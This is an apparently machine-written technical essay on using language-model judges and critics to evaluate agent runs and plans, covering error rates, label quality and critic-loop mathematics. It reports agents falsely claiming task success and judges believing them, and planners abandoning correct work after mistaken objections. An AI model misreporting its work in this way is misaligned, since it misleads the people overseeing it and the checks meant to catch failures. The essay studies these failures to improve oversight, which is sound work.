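No language-model judge had a precision above 70% across the whole test, although several did on individual task sets. These figures make the judges look worse than they were, because successful runs were fairly rare. GPT-4o approved only about 106 of the 811 failed runs (13%), but these made up 30% of its approvals. Lù and colleagues chose precision as their main measure because such errors matter when the approved runs are used to train another agent. Qwen2.5-VL distinguished good runs from bad ones about as well as GPT-4o did, despite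 its lower precision.

The rule-based checkers marked only 55.9% of the successful runs as successful. In one WebArena task, an agent had to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. It correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but failed because the checker accepted only the park's name. Such errors also distorted comparisons between agents. On two task sets, the checkers ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts found GPT-4o more successful.

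### Believing the agent's account

When the judges wrongly approved a run, they often repeated something the agent had written. In one run, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge agreed. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then claimed in its reasoning that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted the claim.

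Other errors came from reading the task carelessly. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

An experiment with GPT-4o mini suggests how much a judge can rely on the agent's account. The judge's discrimination was 0.66 when it saw a text outline of the final page and 0.63 when it saw a screenshot. It was still 0.57 when the judge saw only the agent's actions and reasoning, so most of its ability to tell the runs apart didn't depend on seeing how they ended.

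The judges were much stricter about side effects than about success. The same prompt asked whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that could have unintended consequences. The experts found such actions in 72 of the 1,106 test runs. GPT-4o caught 92% of these, but only 7.7% of the runs it flagged were correct flags, which means that it flagged roughly 860 runs. Its discrimination on this question was about 0.15. GPT-4o was fairly balanced about success and far too strict about side effects within the same reply, so a judge that seems well calibrated on one question may need separate testing on another.

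### Newer judges on the same labels

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, gave newer judges 292 of the test runs, of which 92 had succeeded. Four of the judges were general language models. The study was mainly about decision models, which return probabilities for set questions without writing any text. Kev-4B is a small one. All the judges returned a probability of success, and a run passed if this was at least 0.5:

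| Judge | Precision | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Discrimination | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 98.0% | 65.2% | 0.33 | 0.874 |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 77.3% | 91.5% | 37.0% | 0.55 | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 81.1% | 93.0% | 34.8% | 0.58 | 0.918 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 89.3% | 97.0% | 45.7% | 0.51 | 0.933 |
| Kev-4B | 65.3% | 78.5% | 12.0% | 0.67 | 0.887 |

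The four general models had a precision of 77% to 89%, well above the 2025 ceiling, but they approved only 35% to 65% of the successful runs. Errors had shifted from approving failed runs toward rejecting successful ones. Opus 5.5 had almost the same error rates as the rule-based checkers, whose strictness had been a reason to want language-model judges.

Opus nevertheless ranked the runs best, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.933, but it gave many successful runs a probability of success below 0.5. Its discrimination was 0.51, whereas an area of 0.933 allows about 0.71 at the best cut-off if the evidence is normally distributed with equal spread for successful and failed runs.

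Kev-4B had the highest discrimination in the table because the 0.5 cut-off happened to suit it, not because it judged runs better. When Subramanian raised Kev-4B's cut-off until its precision matched that of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, Kev-4B approved only 29% of the successful runs, less than half as many as GPT-5.6.

The two tests use labels from the same experts but are not directly comparable. Subramanian used about a quarter of the test runs, from fewer task sets, and left out those labelled "unsure". The new judges saw no screenshots, but neither did the 2025 judges that read the text outline. A more important difference is that the new test cut the agent's reasoning to 400 characters per step and the outline of the final page to 12,000 characters. Missing the end of a page could make a judge less likely to approve a run. The 2025 judges also wrote a rationale before giving a verdict, while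 the new judges wrote none.

These differences could account for some of the added strictness, but they didn't make it inevitable, since Kev-4B read the same shortened records and rejected only 12% of the successful runs. Measuring what the newer models contributed would require running old and new models with the same prompt and the same records.

Side effects remained hard to judge. The general models had F1 scores of 0.27 to 0.34 on them, but these scores are imprecise because only 19 of the runs had side effects.

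### Phone agents and the value of more screenshots

The phone study by Wang and colleagues separates the effect of the evidence from the effect of the prompt somewhat better. They collected 931 runs by four agents in 59 Android apps. Two to four graduate students labelled each run. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time, and they settled disagreements by discussion. About 53% of the runs succeeded. Wang and colleagues tested six judging methods, each with five language models, and the 30 judges were between 76% and 91% accurate.

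One method, from a phone-agent benchmark called A3, showed the judge only the last screenshot and a text outline of that screen. The researchers also wrote a simple prompt of their own. It tells the judge to look at the outcome, to count a success that came partway through the run, and to be neither too strict nor too lenient. They tried it with the last screenshot alone and with up to 48 screenshots from the whole run. For GPT-5-mini, the published scores give:

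| Prompt and evidence | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Discrimination | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3 prompt, last screenshot and text outline | 93% | 38% | 0.55 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| Simple prompt, last screenshot | 86% | 18% | 0.68 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| Simple prompt, up to 48 screenshots | 86% | 5% | 0.81 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

Changing the prompt mainly made the judge less strict, since the decision criterion (c) shifted a lot and sensitivity (d′) changed only a little. Adding screenshots made the judge much better at telling successful runs from failed ones. It rejected far fewer successes and caught the same share of failures. The two prompts differ in more than tone, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of asking for balance. The effect of the prompt also depends on the model. With Gemini 3 Flash, the two prompts were about equally accurate when the judge saw only the last screenshot.

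Models given the same instructions could also differ greatly in strictness. With a prompt adapted from another benchmark, SPA-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL approved 40% of the failed runs and rejected only 2% of the successful ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 approved 8% of the failed runs and rejected 21% of the successful ones.

Wang and colleagues then looked at runs that at least four of the five methods from earlier benchmarks had misjudged. GPT-5-mini had 48 such runs, 30 of them false rejections, and Qwen2.5-VL had 78, 71 of them false acceptances.

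GPT-5-mini's most common mistake was to rely too heavily on the last screen. One agent created the requested folder and then moved to another location. The judges rejected the run because the folder wasn't in the final screenshot. They also rejected runs where the change was never visible, as with the song queue. Qwen2.5-VL more often overlooked part of the request. When a user wanted the nearest car park, its judges approved a run in which the agent opened one from the search results without checking the distance.

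Telling both models to be more skeptical would therefore be a poor remedy. It might help Qwen2.5-VL, but GPT-5-mini already rejected too many successful runs and needed to look at more of the record.

The study also tested whether judges favour agents built on the same family of models, which Mohammadi's support-desk test could not settle. Across all six methods, Qwen2.5-VL was 8.8 percentage points harsher on its own family's failed runs than the other judges' verdicts would predict. GPT-5-mini showed no clear bias overall. With the simple prompt, it was 11 points more lenient toward its own family, but that estimate is based on 56 failed runs and is only just statistically distinguishable from zero.

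Precision was a poor guide for choosing a judge to compare agents. Across the 30 judges, it did not correlate with how closely a judge's ranking of the agents matched the human ranking. Balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of successes approved, had a correlation of 0.87 with that match. It ranks judges in the same order as discrimination does.

### Confident claims of success

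Failures are harder for a judge to catch when the agent reports success. If an agent falsely claims to have issued a refund, the judge has to find evidence that it didn't, whereas the judge only has to accept the agent's statement if it admits that it couldn't issue one.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls the second kind a false success. He examined 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service test in which a program compares the final state of the database with the correct one. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 ended with a claim that the task was complete, 753 ended with an admission that it wasn't, and 361 were ambiguous. Advani classified the failed runs by searching their closing messages for certain phrases, and a manual check of 200 agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

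A judge that accepted every closing message as true would therefore catch at least the 753 honest failures, or 44% of the total. It would miss all 616 false successes, a weakness that an overall catch rate for failures can hide.

False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom support. In telecom, the simulated customer could also check and change the state of the device, which might expose false claims before the run ended. But telecom was the only domain with such a customer, and it differed from the rest in other ways.

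Advani then tested how well judges could tell false successes from real ones. He used five models and varied what they saw and how the prompt told them to proceed. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for two of them, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Judge's input or instruction | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 0.488 | 0.576 |
| Closing message removed | 0.521 | 0.640 |
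| Checklist of five completion criteria | 0.494 | 0.576 |
| Only the user's requests and tool outputs | 0.545 | 0.605 |
| Go through the run turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 |
| Correct task specification added | 0.529 | 0.632 |

No combination scored above 0.640, and the other three models did no better than these two. With about 200 runs, each figure has a margin of error of roughly ±0.08, so most differences between the prompts could be due to chance. Neither the checklist nor the turn-by-turn instruction clearly helped, whereas working through every action helped a great deal in Blocksworld. A judge of a service call has to know which database changes the request required and notice when one is missing or wrong.

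GPT-4o, Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B gave runs with a confident closing message a completion score 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs that ended with an admission of failure, whether or not the task had succeeded. False notes from experts swayed Brown and colleagues' judges in a similar way. But removing the closing message raised Sonnet's score only slightly, so the message can't be the whole explanation. The five models are also old by now, and newer ones may do better.

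Advani reports that judges also failed on a second benchmark, AppWorld, where agents operate simulated personal apps. This evidence is much weaker, because the judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task and all 200 runs in the test had failed. Agents had recorded success in half of the runs and failure in the other half. A perfect judge would have called every run incomplete and scored about 0.5, close to the 0.54 that Advani presents as a failure.

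His proposed alternative is a small classifier, trained on labelled runs, that looks for characteristic words or sequences of actions. It scored about 0.83 on new tau2-bench tasks, but only about 0.67 to 0.70 when transferred between the airline and retail domains, so it needs examples from the task it will monitor.

The study also reports that when each method flagged 10% of runs for review, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge only 13%. This comparison is unfair because false successes were much more common in the judge's test. The published precision figures imply that they made up about 45% of the runs there, compared with about 7% in the classifier's test. Even a perfect judge could therefore have found only about 22% of them by flagging 10% of runs.

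### Finding mistakes in successful runs

A test that uses only failed runs can't show whether a judge reports mistakes too readily. Suppose a developer asks a judge to locate the mistake in each run, with "no mistake" as a possible answer. The judge almost never gives that answer for failed runs, so it appears to be very good at detecting mistakes. But it also reports a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

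The discrimination of this hypothetical judge is only about 0.2. With only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its false rejection rate is wide, from 44% to 97%. Even a 44% rate would be a serious problem for anyone using such a judge to decide whether a run had failed.

A successful run can contain a real mistake that the agent later corrected, so a judge that reports a mistake in one isn't always wrong. Having people read the same runs would show how many of the reported mistakes are real. Asking a judge to locate a mistake may also encourage it to report one that isn't there, much as giving a critic the role of fault-finder might. It is safer to ask first whether the run succeeded, and to ask where it went wrong only if the judge says it didn't.

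### When the labels are doubtful

All these error rates depend on knowing which runs really succeeded. Suppose a program checks the work of agents in a command-line terminal, and a judge considers two-thirds of the runs that failed this check to be complete. That figure alone can't show whether the judge is extremely lenient or the program is too strict and many of the judge's approvals are correct.

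In the web-agent data, the rule-based checkers rejected 909 test runs, and experts considered 130 of them (14%) successful. If the terminal verifier is about as strict, most of the judge's approvals in this example are mistakes. But tests for terminal tasks work differently from checks on a web agent's answer, so their error rate could be higher or lower. Error rates also differ between web and phone tasks. Wang and colleagues compared AndroidWorld's built-in checkers with human labels and found that the checkers rejected 13% of successful phone-agent runs, compared with 44% on the web.

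Errors in the labels also limit how good a judge can appear. Suppose a judge agreed with Lù and colleagues' experts on every run, but a developer graded it against the rule-based checkers. The judge would appear to approve 14% of failed runs and reject 16% of successful ones, for a discrimination of 0.69, which is about what GPT-4o scored against the experts. The developer could easily spend weeks trying to improve the judge when the errors were in the labels.

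Human labels have limits too. Before discussion, annotators disagreed on about one run in nine in both the web and the phone study. Some of these disagreements are about what the task meant. In one phone task, which was to start chatting in a messaging app, the agent opened a new conversation with the recipient field active. The annotators counted this as success, but the judges treated sending a message as part of the task, and both readings seem reasonable.

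A run can also reach the right final state in the wrong way. Cao and colleagues, cited by Advani, found that 27% to 78% of the reported successes on an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark broke a procedural rule. If the labels cover only the final state, a judge that rejects such a run is marked wrong, even though a company that requires identity checks before refunds would want a run that skipped them rejected. The developer therefore has to decide whether the judge should assess the outcome, the procedure or both, and use labels that match.

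When a judge and a verifier disagree, someone should read the runs before counting either as correct. Someone should also read some of the runs on which they agree, because both can make the same mistake. For example, both might accept a note that only looks finished if the verifier checks only the screen. Annotators should label a run "unknown" when the log doesn't show whether it succeeded. Otherwise, a judge that has to choose between success and failure will appear too strict or too lenient on those runs, depending on which label the annotator happened to pick.

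## Deciding what to do with the critic's verdict

A developer has to decide when to act on a critic's approval and what to do after a rejection. Both choices depend on the critic's two error rates, how often the planner writes a valid plan, and how many drafts it can write.

### How much a critic improves the accepted plans

Suppose a planner writes drafts until the critic accepts one. Let p be the share of drafts that are valid, a the chance that the critic accepts a valid draft, and b the chance that it accepts an invalid one. The critic's discrimination is a − b.

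A draft is both valid and accepted with probability pa, and both invalid and accepted with probability (1 − p)b. The chance that the critic accepts a draft is therefore

s = pa + (1 − p)b

If the drafts are independent, the loop needs 1/s of them on average, and the share of accepted plans that are valid is

pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

Suppose a share p of plans are valid, and the critic accepts a fraction a of the valid plans and a fraction b of the invalid ones. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a plan is valid by a/b, so the share of accepted plans that are valid is higher than p only if a is greater than b.

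The table covers three cases. The first and third use the error rates that Stechly and colleagues measured for GPT-4, with p set to GPT-4's success rate on a single attempt. The second uses a hypothetical critic that is much stricter.

| Case | p | a | b | Accepted plans that are valid | Average drafts | No acceptance in 15 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0.40 | 0.845 | 0.186 | 75% | 2.2 | under 0.1% |
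| Stricter critic | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 84% | 5.3 | 4% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.04 | 0.029 | 0.005 | 19% | 167 | 91% |

The stricter critic's discrimination is 0.35, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 in Blocksworld, but a larger share of the plans it accepts are valid because its a/b is 8, while GPT-4's is about 4.6. A critic that wrongly rejects most valid plans can still be useful if new drafts are easy to generate.

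In Mystery Blocksworld, a loop limited to 15 drafts usually ends without an accepted plan. The 19% figure is also very uncertain, because GPT-4 accepted only three valid and two invalid plans in that test.

### How many drafts to allow

With a limit of N drafts, the chance of ending with a valid, accepted plan is (pa/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N], a formula that Iyengar (2026) derives in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. The table applies it to the two critics with p = 0.40:

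| Drafts allowed | GPT-4's Blocksworld rates: valid / invalid / none accepted | Stricter critic: valid / invalid / none accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% / 11% / 55% | 16% / 3% / 81% |
| 5 | 71% / 24% / 5% | 55% / 10% / 35% |
| 15 | 75% / 25% / 0% | 81% / 15% / 4% |

If the planner gets only one draft, using either critic reduces the number of valid plans delivered, since 40% would be valid without a critic, but far fewer invalid plans get through. The stricter critic delivers more valid plans than the more lenient one only when the planner is allowed at least 11 drafts.

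Iyengar found the same pattern with a language model that judged software fixes. With one attempt per bug, filtering the fixes cut the share of bugs solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. The best policy was no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter filter with four or more.

### Why real loops do worse

For Blocksworld, the formula predicts that a loop of up to 15 drafts will solve about 75% of problems, but GPT-4's self-critique loop solved 55%. One reason is that GPT-4 judged its own plans less accurately than it judged plans in the full test set. It accepted 96% of its own valid plans (a = 0.96) and 38% of its invalid ones (b = 0.38). At those rates, if 40% of drafts are valid (p = 0.40), only 63% of accepted plans would be valid.

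Drafts for the same problem also tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose GPT-4 always solved 40 of 100 problems and never solved the other 60. The average p would still be 0.40, but any plan the critic accepted for the 60 hard problems would be invalid. Given 15 drafts per problem, the critic would nearly always accept one, and only 41% of accepted plans would be valid.

Real planners fall between this extreme and full independence. In Iyengar's example, Llama 3 8B solved competition maths problems on an average of 27% of attempts. If the attempts were independent, ten per problem would solve 96% of the problems at least once. In fact they solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

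A plan accepted after many rejections deserves more suspicion than one accepted on the first attempt. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed a limited set of tests. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later acceptances came mostly from hard tasks and were more often wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same trend for maths answers that people rechecked.

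The critic's errors also repeat. In Iyengar's data, a third of the 11,015 wrong maths answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges, so voting helped little. If a planner keeps making the same plausible mistake, a critic that misses it once will probably miss it again.

Finally, the formula assumes that a rejection doesn't change the quality of the next draft. When the planner revises in response to a mistaken objection, it can replace a valid plan with an invalid one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, model this with two rates: the chance k that a correct answer survives a round of revision, and the chance f that revision fixes a wrong one. If accuracy before a round is A, accuracy afterwards is

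kA + f(1 − A)

If each round of revision keeps a correct plan correct with probability k and fixes a wrong one with probability f, accuracy approaches f/(1 − k + f) over many rounds, whatever its initial value. If k = 0.90 and f = 0.15, the limit is 60%, so revision would raise the accuracy of a planner that starts at 40% and lower that of one that starts at 80%. This two-rate model fitted the results of five rounds of revision well across a range of language models and tasks. In those tests the prompt just asked the question again, so the rates for revision after a critic's objection could be quite different.

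### When a second model is the better critic

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured how much critics improve results, using 37 open-weight models and nine tasks, including Sudoku, logic puzzles, maths and factual questions. Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. This gain is 35 percentage points in the Blocksworld case above and 44 for the stricter critic.

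Verifier gain is the improvement a loop would approach with unlimited attempts, so it doesn't account for how many drafts are needed. Lu and colleagues tested whether it predicts real improvements in 144 pairings of 12 models, letting the answering model try up to ten times. Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more, and verifier gain matched the actual improvement more closely with ten attempts than with three.

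Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from a critic in the same family, such as another size of Llama, and most from a critic in a different family. Models that were better at solving the tasks did not gain more from self-checking. They were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept those from other families.

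Lu and colleagues suggest that critics favour answers resembling their own. Critics accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more like theirs. Another explanation is that newer reasoning models have already checked their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models' answers, but in 1–2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

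However, this comparison doesn't separate the critic's skill from the planner's accuracy. Verifier gain can't exceed 1 − p, where p is the planner's accuracy, so a planner that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points. A strong model checking itself has little room to improve, while in the cross-family tests it often checks weaker models that have much more. A strong model's mistakes may also be harder for any critic to spot. A developer choosing between two critics should therefore compare them on drafts from the same planner.

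Critics also helped more with maths, logic and Sudoku than with factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Checking a plan against written rules is more like the maths and logic tasks. The largest models tested had 72 billion parameters, and none of the tests involved revision over several turns, so the results may not apply to current frontier models working as agents.

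### Choosing a response to a rejection

The share of the critic's rejections that are mistaken is p(1 − a)/(1 − s), which is 11% for the Blocksworld critic and 30% for the stricter one. This share also depends on the planner. If p rises to 0.90 and the Blocksworld critic keeps the same error rates, 63% of its rejections are mistaken. A critic that was useful with a weak planner can therefore do harm with a better one.

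The main options suit different critics:

| Response | Critic rejects too much | Critic accepts too much |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the draft | Risky, because many rejected drafts are sound | Usually reasonable, because most objections have a cause |
| Write a fresh draft | Good if drafts are cheap | Allow only a few, since each is another chance to accept a flaw |
| Ask for the failing step | Good if someone or something can check that step | Can guide a revision |
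| Abstain | Discards a lot of sound work | Sensible after a few rejections |
| Refer to a person | Good if there are few enough rejections to read | Not enough unless the person also reads some approvals |

**Revising** works best when the fault is local. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that revises research papers in response to AI reviews. The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons, but only 2 of 18 in the underlying idea. A plan with one missing step is therefore probably worth revising, but one that takes the wrong approach may need to be replaced.

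The planner may accept a mistaken objection. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tested five Gemini models with mistaken complaints from users. In one set of code reviews, the models broke working code in 9% to 28% of cases. Telling them to stand firm made them reject valid corrections too. Having the agent record its main claims, evidence and confidence before it saw the complaint worked better, cutting the rate in those reviews to at most 0.2%. Writing the same record afterwards helped very little.

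Bui's agents then used the record to decide how to respond to a complaint. If it was vague and the evidence for the work was strong, they kept the work and asked which case had failed. If it was specific, they checked the reported fault before changing anything. A planner could treat a critic's objections the same way. It could keep a plan if the only objection is that the plan "seems risky", but check step 5 if the objection is that this step picks up a covered block.

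The wording of the objection may matter too. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) found that criticism of a model's reasoning did not make GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-5.2 abandon correct answers unless the criticism also said that the earlier answer was wrong. The test covered only 20 correct answers per model, but passing on the specific objection without the verdict takes no extra work.

**Writing a fresh draft** avoids misleading criticism because the planner never sees the critic's comments. Some evidence suggests that even an accurate record of failure can do harm. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes cases where small models became more likely to repeat a failed action once it was in their context.

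Fresh drafts are less useful if they are all alike. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) grouped solutions to hard maths problems by their approach. Drawing 32 samples instead of 2 raised the average number of approaches only from about 1.2 to 2.5. They also had small models revise eight solutions for four rounds, then took the most common answer. On one maths test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 58.0% this way, compared with 29.6% when a separate scoring model chose among eight unrevised solutions.

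However, the revision method used 104 model calls per problem to write and revise the solutions, while the alternative used eight. Most of the gain also remained when the model rewrote its solutions without any written criticism, which scored 55.6%.

**Asking for the failing step** turns a general rejection into a claim that is easier to check. If the critic rejects step 5 because block B is covered, a person only needs to check whether B is covered at that step. But the critic may name the wrong step, as GPT-4 usually did in Blocksworld.

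Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, use the critic's scores to select a range of steps instead. They use failed runs in which the decisive error is known to make the range wide enough to include the error, for example, 90% of the time. The same guarantee then holds on average for new failed runs of the same kind. The agent can go back to the start of the range and try again, or a person can read only that part. The method assumes that the run failed, so it can't correct a critic that rejects sound runs.

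Going back part of the way can save work, but only if the agent can undo its actions. In *AquaMend* (2026), simulated agents rechecked the doubtful facts, then undid only the work that depended on them. This corrected 99.9% of episodes, compared with 79.9% for restarting and 20.4% for a method that only rolled back. When a correction required undoing an irreversible action, the system escalated the case instead.

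**Abstaining** makes sense when an invalid plan does much more harm than a valid one does good. If the harm is C times the good, acting on a critic's approval is better than abstaining only when the odds that the approved plan is valid exceed C to 1. Those odds are about 3 to 1 for the Blocksworld critic and 5.3 to 1 for the stricter one. When C is 4, only the stricter critic's approvals are worth acting on.

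Because the odds that an accepted attempt is correct get worse with each rejection, it can be better to stop early. Stroebl and colleagues found that, at one assumed penalty for accepting a wrong solution, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computation was free. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero. They used program tests as the critic, so a developer would need to work out the limit for a language-model critic separately.

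**Referring rejections to a person** corrects false rejections but not false acceptances. If the Blocksworld critic reviews 1,000 plans, of which 900 are valid, it rejects about 221. A reviewer who reads all the rejected plans finds 139 sound ones and 81 flawed ones. The other 19 flawed plans are among the 779 unread approvals. If the critic accepts too many flawed plans, the reviewer's time is better spent on approvals where a mistake would be serious, or on those that came after several rejections.

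### When to write a partial checker instead

A partial checker is a program that tests only some of the ways a plan can fail. For example, a Blocksworld checker that tracks only which blocks are covered would catch "pick up B" while A is on B.

If such a program rejects no valid plans and catches half of the invalid ones that the critic would accept, it halves b and doubles the odds that an accepted plan is valid. In the Blocksworld case, the share of accepted plans that are valid rises from 75% to 86%, and the average number of drafts rises from 2.2 to 2.5. The hypothetical stricter critic reached 84% and needed an average of 5.3 drafts.

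The checker has to catch flaws that the critic misses, so a developer should start by reading the critic's false acceptances. If many of them break the same written rule, and the log contains the facts needed to test it, a short program is likely to be the easier fix. For instance, a refund agent's log should show whether an eligibility check came before the refund and whether the two amounts match. If the log lacks the facts, getting them may still be simple. Cui and colleagues observe that verifying a computer task mostly involves reading files and web pages, which doesn't change the environment.

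No published study appears to compare the work of writing a checker with that of tuning a prompt. Tuning usually takes more work than it seems to, because the developer has to test each new wording on both flawed and sound plans, and test again when the model changes. A checker's verdicts stay the same until the rules or the log format change. The developer still has to test it on sound plans, especially if it runs several checks, because their false rejections add up.

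Stechly and colleagues propose combining many partial critics, each judging what it has the information to judge, and accepting a plan only when all of them agree. Programs would check the rules that someone can state exactly, and the language model would judge the rest. If the main complaint is that plans don't match what the user wanted, there may be no rule to program, and improving the prompt is a better use of time.
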